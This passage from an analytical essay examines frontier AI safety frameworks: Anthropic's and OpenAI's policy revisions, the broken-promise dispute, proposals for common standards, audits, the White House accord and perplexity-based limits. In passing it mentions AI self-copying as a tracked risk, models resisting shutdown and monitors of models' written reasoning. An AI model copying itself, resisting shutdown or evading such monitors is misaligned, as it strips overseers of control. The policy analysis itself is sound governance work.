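When asked in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* whether these commitments were too vague and weak, Karnofsky largely agreed. He described them as an attempt to signal intentions and thought solving the coordination problem would take a different mechanism. He argued against a stricter rule, such as pausing unless there is evidence that competitors are careful, because it could force a pause that had serious downsides and that nobody thought was a good idea.

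By version 3.4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the scenarios do not cover. This gives some indication of Anthropic's attitude but creates no duty, since Anthropic was already free to pause.

### The charge of broken promises

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, criticised OpenAI's 2025 revision in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In the beta version, OpenAI had promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations. Stein-Perlman says that OpenAI ignored this promise and another to test models fine-tuned for misuse. Version 2 has what he calls a "weaker but more honest" policy, under which outsiders test a model only if OpenAI decides that the deployment warrants it.

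Stein-Perlman liked the clause about competitors, partly because it might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. But he did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the competitor, and he thought the framework was too weak to constrain the company in any case. The framework requires a High model's safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which he considered too vague to establish how much assurance is enough.

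Anthropic's 2026 revision drew much angrier criticism because more people had believed the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said Anthropic would pause if it could not protect its models against state-backed hackers. Habryka had replied that this level of security was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it.

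Most of those conversations were private, but one exchange was public. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had been describing the text as it stood, not claiming that it would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that points worried users to its privacy policy, then changes the policy and sends their private messages to third parties.

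Habryka's argument is stronger, because the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and describing a text that Anthropic could change doesn't answer that. But Hubinger probably believed in the promise too. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force a pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on it, which was at about 0% by April 2026.

Other critics focused on the people who had relied on the policy. The commenter aysja wrote that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then commitments entirely, and that some had made career decisions based on that expectation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to promote voluntary policies when governments were more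 open to strict regulation.

Karnofsky accepted that there was probably some truth in this, but had seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it. That is a fair objection, since much of the evidence is critics' recollections. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and said that much of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were. Thomas called this "pretty poor judgement" and accepted a share of the blame.

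Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn" and said it was still committed to matching competitors who behaved well. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic should stop using the word "committed" and say what it intends to do.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic's defenders point out that it always reserved the right to revise its policy. Anthropic calls the policy "a living document", and Karnofsky says he would never have agreed to one that could change only in its details. His own position has been consistent, since he wrote about escape clauses well before joining Anthropic, and even Habryka exempts him from the complaint.

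This defence shows that Anthropic followed its own rules, but not that outsiders were wrong to rely on the promise. A general right to revise is not a warning that Anthropic might drop its central commitment. In version 1.0, Anthropic even rejected the reasoning behind the later change, writing that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable from its own. Readers had clearer warning from 2024, when Anthropic widened the escape clause in version 2.0.

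The defence also weakens any claim Anthropic makes for its current policy. If the right to revise means that nobody should have relied on the old promises, the same applies to the new ones.

Karnofsky also says the rewrite took a year of work, and thinks it is inaccurate to say that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes. A slow process does offer some protection, since a company that needs a year to revise its policy can't drop a safeguard just before a release.

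But no rule made the process slow. Anthropic published version 2.2 only 44 days after version 2.1. The rewrite probably took so long because it was large and included new kinds of document.

Anthropic also did most of this work in private. According to Thomas, many staff could see discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2 that spring with the old commitment still in place. A company can reasonably debate a change before deciding on it, but during that year outsiders relied on a promise that insiders knew was in doubt, and they learned of the revision all at once.

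The most persuasive reply is that an honest revision is better than a promise the company is going to break. Williams and Freund take this view on balance, as do several of the harshest critics. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right, and Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting the change in advance. OpenAI, by contrast, left a neglected promise of independent audits in its framework for 16 months, and anyone who believed it was worse off than a reader of the weaker text that replaced it.

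Accepting this reply creates a time inconsistency for the critics. Once a developer has decided to drop a promise, outsiders do best to welcome an honest announcement, because punishing it might encourage the next developer to hide the change. But if developers expect to be welcomed, they lose little by dropping promises, and the loss from revising in the earlier example stays near 3.

Habryka and Mowshowitz therefore think that Anthropic should lose trust even if the revision was right. That loss of trust would give developers a reason to be careful about what they promise. Karnofsky worries that developers who expect punishment for any loosening will promise less in the first place. He says he would have argued for a far less ambitious first policy if he had known how people would treat later changes.

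That might be acceptable, because a modest promise that a company keeps is more useful to someone deciding where to work, or whether to regulate, than an ambitious one that it abandons when keeping it becomes hard. But Anthropic's ambitious policy also led the company to build safeguards it might otherwise have neglected, and a first version that promised less could have lost some of that benefit.

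### Telling improvement from retreat

Ideally a developer would lose 15 in trust for abandoning a useful safeguard and 3 for correcting a mistake. That requires outsiders to tell the two apart, and they can't rely on the developer's explanation, because the developer would probably describe both as improvements. They can instead check when the change came, who gains from it, whether the developer gave its reason before it needed one, and whether it added a replacement safeguard. The table applies these tests to five changes.

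| Change | Timing | Who gains | Reason public before the need arose | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0: tests every six months, not three | After a round of tests finished three days late | Anthropic's teams, and the public if tests improve | No | None, but a large rise in computing power still triggers tests |
| OpenAI 2: clause on competitors | Before any model reached High | OpenAI | Yes | Public notice, and safeguards stricter than the competitor's |
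| Anthropic 2.2: more insiders excluded | Eight days before the company first used ASL-3 | Anthropic | No | None |
| Anthropic 3.0: no general promise to hold models back | When leaders thought ASL-4 might apply within two years | Anthropic, and the public if careful developers do more good by continuing | Partly, in the escape clause | Risk Reports and a Roadmap |
| Anthropic 3.4: research threshold harder to cross | A week before the cut-off date of a Risk Report | Anthropic | No | None |

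The exclusion of more insiders in version 2.2 does worst. Anthropic's reasoning was plausible, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but the company should have had to present much more evidence than a paragraph in a changelog. The change to the research threshold in version 3.4 also does badly, although Anthropic gave a detailed and sensible account of what the threshold is for.

Timing is the easiest test to apply and to misread, because developers learn most about a threshold when a model is close to it. Some suspiciously timed changes will therefore be real corrections. The longer testing interval may be one, since Anthropic said that the three-day delay had let its teams draw out the model's abilities better, which improved the results.

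A developer can also be retreating from a requirement when it changes its framework before the requirement applies. Anthropic rewrote its policy before any model needed ASL-4 safeguards, but its leaders already expected the requirement to become very expensive. Judging such a change depends on knowing when the developer first expected the cost, and outsiders usually find that out only later, if at all.

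Almost every loosening benefits the developer, so the fact that a company gains from one proves little. Asking who benefits is more informative when a revision goes against the company's interests, as when Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. When a change helps the developer, the developer should be able to name someone else who gains and explain how. For instance, the public could benefit from better tests, and outsiders could check whether the tests improved after Anthropic lengthened the interval between them.

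A developer's reason for changing its framework is good evidence if the developer published it early, because it could not have invented the reason to avoid a particular burden. But the reason has to be specific. "Competitors may be less careful" is true at almost any time and could justify almost any change. OpenAI's clause is better because the company said in advance what a competitor would have to do and what OpenAI would then disclose.

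A replacement safeguard should protect against the same danger as the one it replaces. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is the hardest case to judge because the company added a lot, including reports that have already revealed embarrassing facts about it. Under the old promise, Anthropic would not have released a model without adequate safeguards, but under the new one, people may already be using such a model when the public learns from a Risk Report that it is dangerous.

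## The argument for a common standard now

A common standard would give readers an outside measure of how careful a developer ought to be, which they can't get by comparing a new version of its safety framework with the old one. The standard could cover thresholds, tests, safeguards or procedures. Its supporters expect it to let outsiders compare developers, give auditors something to check against, strengthen the weakest frameworks, make caution less of a disadvantage, and spare new developers from inventing their own frameworks.

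Supporters of a common standard want it now because models have started to cross the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks. OpenAI designated Astra Critical in September 2026, and two months later Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for automated research. Both companies then decided what to do under rules they had written themselves.

### Comparing developers

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but outsiders can't look up an equivalent rating for Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Both companies have a threshold for automated research, but they define the research speedup differently and measure it from different baselines. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, argued that differences like these make it hard to compare frameworks.

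One US proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would replace developers' own thresholds with a common hazard scale, similar to the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities. Government agencies and national laboratories would have six months to define and publish the scale, which would set levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires.

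The nuclear comparison also suggests why this would be difficult. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AI, so officials would probably have to define many of the levels in words, which two assessors could apply differently.

Developers already nearly agree on a threshold in biology, and it has this weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on the subject found that six members' frameworks shared one idea, with slight variations: a model becomes dangerous when it significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological weapon. The table compares the frameworks' wordings as of May 2025.

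| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | Enough to produce and deploy a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources in 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | People with few resources | A substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
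| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Enough to succeed at complex biological work | Resources available now |
| Microsoft | People with low skill | Significantly lower barriers | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |

A single model could cross some of these thresholds and not others. If public tools have improved a great deal since 2021, a new model might let a novice do much more than they could then but little more than they can now. It would cross OpenAI's threshold but perhaps not Amazon's. The companies also define novices differently. Microsoft treated someone with a technical education as medium-skilled and put help for that person one level below help for the low-skilled, whereas OpenAI's definition of a novice requires a technical background.

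The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges most of this. It considers the meaning of "significant" unsettled and finds full agreement only on the need to measure help for low-skilled people. It also says it is unclear what combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. As an industry body, it has some reason to present its members as agreeing. Still, six companies reached similar wording without a standards body, so a body writing a common threshold could start with biology. It would then have to settle the baseline and the amount of help, because these determine whether a particular model crosses the threshold.

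### Giving auditors something to check

An auditor who has only the developer's own framework can check whether the developer followed it, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Such an audit would also have missed the gap in OpenAI's rules behind the breach at Hugging Face.

The paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as both checking a company's claims and assessing its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. It describes a meaningful set of standards and strong incentives to comply as critical.

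A common standard alone would not make audits trustworthy. Developers can now substantially influence when outsiders carry out assessments that use confidential information, what those assessments cover and what the public gets to read. To limit a developer's control over what an audit covers, a standard would have to list subjects that every audit must include. It would also need rules on publication, since Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment in October 2026 show how much information can be withheld from readers.

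### Raising the weakest frameworks

SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to measure how much developers could improve by copying one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. For each criterion, it gives every framework a score, with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

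They then calculated that a developer matching the highest score any of the twelve had earned on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The table gives the figures for the four groups of criteria.

| Group | Combined best scores | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards | 54% | 21% | 33 |
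| Identification of risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The 54% combines the best score on each criterion, so it is not any real company's score. Suppose two developers were graded on two equally weighted criteria, and one scored 80% and 0% while the other scored 0% and 80%. Each would score 40% overall, but their combined best would be 80%. A large gap can therefore mean that developers have different strengths, without any of them being far ahead.

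Every practice that contributes to the 54% appears, at least in part, in some developer's framework, so a competitor can't easily argue that it is impossible to promise. But a developer that adopted all of them would take on a combined burden that no company has yet accepted. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a written commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that companies may not act as their documents describe.

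Whether a framework that scored 54% would make models safer depends on whether the criteria are right. They come from an earlier proposal for managing AI risks, based partly on practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Siméon Campos was first author of the proposal and also worked on the scoring study. Under the proposal, a developer should state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity, and specify its safeguards in advance. Holden Karnofsky thinks specifying safeguards too early did harm at Anthropic. A company that agreed with him would lose marks for deliberately leaving safeguards unspecified, and the score could not show whether that choice was a mistake.

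Cohere's low score also needs careful interpretation. Its framework concentrates on dangers such as malware and insecure code, while the study is about catastrophic risks. A company that doesn't build the most capable models may have less need for some of the practices that earn points in the study.

Developers could improve their governance a lot by copying existing practices. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, although Anthropic's scored 75% on the latter. Other industries have used such arrangements for years. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may explain the large gap, whereas risk analysis for frontier AI may need methods that people are still developing. Even the combined best score for analysis was only 39%, and no developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would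 tolerate. A standard written today could therefore draw on much better material for governance than for risk analysis.

Getting the weakest developers to adopt a standard is harder than showing that they could improve. A standard that all twelve companies accepted might end up closer to the median than to the 54%, and companies already above that minimum could treat it as enough. The weakest may also not take part. Six companies that signed the Seoul commitments had no framework in METR's index, even though those commitments let each company choose its own thresholds.

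### The cost of caution

OpenAI's new monitoring uses a lot of computing power. If only OpenAI does this monitoring, its competitors can use the equivalent resources to improve their models or lower their prices. That advantage disappears if they all do it, though every company then has less computing power for other work.

The same reasoning applies to delays. Suppose a safety check takes two months. A company that does the check alone releases its model two months late and may lose customers, but if every company does it, they still release their models in the same order. Anthropic gave up its promise to hold models back mainly because it could not rely on competitors to do the same. A common standard with a duty to pause would address that problem.

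A common standard could also stop developers from becoming less careful in response to one another. Several frameworks measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have released, and Stelling and colleagues point out that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. With a shared fixed limit, a careless release by one company would not change what the others are allowed to do.

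The case for a common standard depends on which developers join and whether anyone can detect cheating. If the standard is voluntary, a company can gain by staying out or by quietly skipping a safety check that others carry out, and the advantage grows as more developers comply. Laws reduce this problem within a jurisdiction, but not for developers outside it.

A standard can also shift costs onto competitors in ways that have little to do with safety. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to start a standards body of their own. Rules based on what these three already do would cost them little but might be expensive for a smaller company, even one that could control the same danger more simply.

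### A template for new developers

A developer writing its first framework can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR released into the public domain. It combines finished text with gaps for the developer to fill. It draws mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice and partly on METR's survey of existing frameworks.

The template is most helpful where a new company would struggle to do its own research. For chemical and biological weapons, a model reaches the danger point if it significantly helps non-experts with weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. Testing this in a laboratory trial would be slow and expensive. Under the template, the developer instead compares its model's results on biology tests with those of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, whose developers had already applied stricter safeguards as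 a precaution. If the results are similar, the developer presumes that its model is dangerous unless better evidence shows otherwise.

Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of customers who want to use its advanced biological abilities. It must also monitor use, filter harmful outputs, and confirm that thousands of hours of attempts have failed to find a universal jailbreak. Before developing the model, it must have security that can stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights.

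METR warns that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework, that the example thresholds are not part of the European code, and that the safeguards may not be sufficient for the dangers they are listed with. A new developer might copy the template without doing the analysis that would reveal such problems.

Some of the template's thresholds are also out of date. One threshold for automated research is a model that can complete, half the time, realistic machine-learning projects that take experts at least eight hours. METR last updated the template in August 2025. Six months later, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's own tasks, mostly in software. Every developer using the template must define at least one level beyond what its current models can do, so a company at the frontier would probably have to write the next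 level itself. Companies further behind, which are the most likely to need help, could use more of the text as it stands.

### Early-warning abilities and existing standards

Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers stop writing separate thresholds and adopt a shared list of "precursory capabilities". These are the component abilities a model would develop on the way to a dangerous capability. In biology, they might include finding mistakes in a laboratory protocol or helping to obtain restricted materials. Both resemble the warning signs that the Frontier Model Forum lists.

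A standards organisation would agree on the list with companies, governments and academics, and frameworks would then refer to it. The Frontier Model Forum could arrange a preliminary agreement. Pistillo also wants developers to commit to preparing safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) at several points in a model's development, and to revise their frameworks in light of them. He calls the result "frontier safety policies plus" (FSPs Plus).

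The component abilities needed for an attack are easier to test than the whole attack, and testing them could give more warning. If two companies tested for the same components, outsiders could also see which model was further along. But experts can list the components only if they understand how the harm would happen. OpenAI dropped self-copying as a tracked risk in 2025 because its account of how self-copying would lead to harm was not yet mature, and a committee writing a common standard would have no better account to work from. A model might also reach a dangerous ability by a route that the list omits.

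Companies in other dangerous industries already use general rules for managing risk from standards bodies. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, an Oxford-led memo (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), compares some of these rules with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. It focuses on ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies ISO 31000 to AI.

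The frameworks have concrete thresholds, and some also have incident reporting channels and outside testing. The general standards rarely address any of these. But the frameworks often omit the reasoning that connects a threshold to a risk, which the standards require. A developer might say that its model reached a certain level on a test without saying how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. The standards also make top management accountable for handling risk while a separate body oversees it, and they stress giving the responsible people enough resources, which most of the five frameworks leave vague.

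Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. They say a future standard should have developers justify each threshold, relate it to the severity and likelihood of harm, and decide beforehand how they might respond to a bad result, such as by strengthening safeguards or stopping development. It should also specify when developers must involve outside experts. Most of this concerns how a company reaches and defends a decision, so it doesn't require agreement on which biology test is best.

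Campos and others at SaferAI also contributed to the memo, so it doesn't independently confirm the view of good practice behind the scoring study. Another difficulty is that ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is longer than safety frameworks have existed. A standard on that timetable could include lasting duties, such as justifying thresholds, but it would be poorly suited to specifying the tests themselves, and it could lock in a bad approach.

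### The White House accord

The latest attempt at common rules is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI in general. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere, which all have frameworks, did not sign.

The accord's two-page text describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It sets no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

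| Layer | What the companies agreed to do, and when |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
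| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The controls must cover risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and keep models from entering systems in unintended ways. The other three layers concern who checks the controls. The SaferAI study found that developers had the most room to improve by copying one another in this area, so the accord sets a standard where the industry is most ready for one. It doesn't contain a shared capability threshold or a required test.

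The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so more detailed rules may follow. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Trump called it morally binding, but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

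The most specific criticism comes from Desai (2026), who objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could therefore keep its promise by hiring the firm that helped design its controls, agreeing on a narrow scope and publishing a favourable report. It would satisfy the accord just as well as a developer that invited a thorough examination by people with no other business with the company.

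Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of their work. Schellman could gain business if developers had to hire firms like it, so Desai has a financial interest in how much accreditation is required. But the omission is real, and *Frontier AI Auditing* had argued for shared standards eight months before the accord. Desai also warns that a very expensive process would exclude smaller developers, which is a reason to keep the requirements modest.

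The timetable makes the lack of criteria more awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards for controls are due. Stan notes that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal, so unless the six companies first agree on common criteria, an auditor may have to assess each company largely against rules that company wrote.

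## The argument against converging too early

The White House accord contains no shared capability threshold or required test. This may be prudent, though supporters of a common standard regard it as a gap. Nobody yet knows which approach to safety frameworks works best, and developers can produce evidence about that by trying different ones. Once they have all adopted the same approach, it may be hard to change. If so, agreeing on the details now would be premature.

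The claim that nobody knows which approach is best is easy to defend. Anthropic abandoned numbered safety levels for future models after more than two years, while Google DeepMind kept its own levels and added to them, and nothing since then has shown which company was right. It is less obvious that this variety produces useful evidence, or that developers would find a shared choice hard to undo.

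### Lock-in and the keyboard

Lock-in occurs when a shared approach is so hard to switch away from that it persists even when people know of a better one. The usual example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how an inventor rearranged the keys around 1870 to stop the typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, from jamming. Later machines avoided the jamming, and some offered a layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. There were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s, but by the mid-1890s the whole industry was moving to QWERTY.

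David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists developed on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. A typewriter was useful only to an employer who could find someone trained on its layout. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more attractive, and each new machine made QWERTY training more attractive. Typists could not easily relearn the keys, but manufacturers could change them cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted.

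David compares this process to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn at random goes back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and after a second red ball it rises to 3/4. In versions where being ahead brings a large enough advantage, one colour eventually takes over, but nobody can predict which. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. In the model, chance events can commit an economy to a technology that is not necessarily efficient, and ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo the result.

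A worse technology can survive even if everyone would gain by switching together. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that people stay with the old technology unless the present value of the gain from the new one exceeds the cost of switching. Someone who switches alone may bear the full cost and gain very little.

But the keyboard may be a poor example. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the Dvorak layout. David had cited a US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on Dvorak recovered its cost within ten days. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first day to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four days to the average of its last four, which understated the QWERTY group's improvement. Laboratory evidence also counts against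 lock-in. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Hossain and Morgan tested whether people in a market would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases where they did.

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the modest claim that past choices influence later ones from the much stronger claim that they lock us into bad ones. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak, its history supports only the modest claim. Arthur's model still shows that lock-in can happen, but not that it happens often, so anyone who predicts lock-in in AI safety has to show that the conditions for it are present there.

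Some of the conditions that lock in a standard, making it hard to replace, apply to AI safety frameworks. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* points out that a railway benefits from using the same gauge as the lines it connects to, and a developer would similarly benefit from using the standard that auditors already know. Companies would build tests for that standard, and laws might refer to it. But a standards body could tell all AI developers to change at once, while the typists and manufacturers who kept using the QWERTY keyboard had no organisation that could do this. Developers have also completely rewritten their own frameworks within a few years. Lock-in therefore seems a more serious danger for a standard written into law than for one that a single body can amend.

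Early agreement could do harm even if switching were easy. If every developer uses the same approach, nobody gathers evidence about the alternatives, and the industry may never find out that one of them is better.

### When every developer misses the same thing

A common standard also spreads its mistakes to everyone who uses it. Suppose six developers write their frameworks independently, and each framework has a 10% chance of missing a particular danger. The chance that all six miss it is one in a million (0.1⁶). If all six developers use one such framework instead, the chance is 10%.

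The same numbers can also support a common standard. With six independent frameworks, the chance that at least one developer misses the danger is 47% (1 − 0.9⁶), but with the shared framework it is still 10%. If one unguarded model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared framework is much safer. Variety is better when a developer that notices the danger can warn the others in time.

Even without a formal standard, frameworks can share a blind spot because developers borrow from one another. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) identified a possible blind spot in the first version of Anthropic's policy and argued that the analysis extended to other companies' frameworks. The policy defined a catastrophe as something a single model directly causes. But an attacker could combine several models, each of which had passed its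 tests, to do something none of them could do alone.

### Settling now or waiting a year

As an invented example, suppose the industry has two possible approaches, and the right one is worth 100 and the wrong one 40. If developers choose today, they pick the right one 60% of the time, for an average of 76 (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40). If they try both for a year first, they pick the right one 90% of the time, for an average of 94 (0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40), minus the harm from spending that year without a standard. Settling now is better if that harm exceeds 18.

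The 18 is the improvement in the chance of choosing correctly times the difference in value between the approaches (0.3 × 60). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Settling now is better if the year costs more than |
|---|---|
| The original example | 18 |
| The trial raises the chance of choosing correctly only to 65% | 3 |
| The wrong approach is worth 85, not 40 | 4.5 |
| Developers can settle now and switch after the trial, at a cost of 10 | 4.2 |

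In the last row, developers adopt their best guess today, keep testing the alternative, and switch if the trial favours it. They would switch 42% of the time, at an average cost of only 4.2: 36% because the guess was wrong and the trial revealed it (0.4 × 0.9), and 6% because the trial misled them (0.6 × 0.1). If switching cost more than about 43, the industry would be locked in, because switching would not be worthwhile even when the trial favoured the alternative. The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard a standard is to change and whether anyone would keep testing alternatives after it was adopted.

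A year without a standard is probably riskier now than it was in 2023, because models have begun to cross developers' thresholds. The trial may also be less informative than it seems. METR's latest doubling time implies that time horizons grow about tenfold in a year, so safeguards that work on this year's models could fail on next year's.

The balance between experimenting and settling also varies between parts of a framework. Developers would learn little from another year of trying internal auditors and risk officers, which other industries already use. People know much less about which tests show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, so developers could learn more by trying several.

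### Persuasion

Two leading developers made opposite decisions about persuasion within six months. OpenAI dropped it from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer test models for persuasion before release. Instead, it would restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations after release.

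Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios it had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants.

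There were reasonable arguments for both choices. A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than a chemical attack. Persuasion can also be useful. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots were good at getting people to question conspiracy theories, so a test that shows a model is persuasive doesn't show that it will do harm. But Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, thought OpenAI's decision was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them.

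If the industry had settled on OpenAI's list in April 2025, Google DeepMind might not have run its studies with people. If it had instead made testing mandatory, OpenAI would have had to run tests it might have found uninformative. This case supports waiting because neither company had strong enough evidence to justify imposing its choice on the other.

Regulation has since brought the two companies somewhat closer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and still thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Both companies now list the danger but deal with it differently, which is roughly what opponents of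 early convergence would want.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI can learn from their different approaches to manipulation only if they measure the results. Google DeepMind would need to show whether its studies predict what people later do with its models, and OpenAI would need to show how many manipulation campaigns its monitoring catches and how long they run before being caught. Without those figures, the companies could use different methods for years without knowing which was better.

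### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a common measure for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Lower values are better for both.

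Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and would not cross the first until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed the idea on 30 November. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

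Such a limit could help with dangers that nobody has listed. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. A limit on general ability would apply whatever those abilities turn out to be, while a threshold for biological weapons can't detect abilities of another kind.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that later teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems.

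Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

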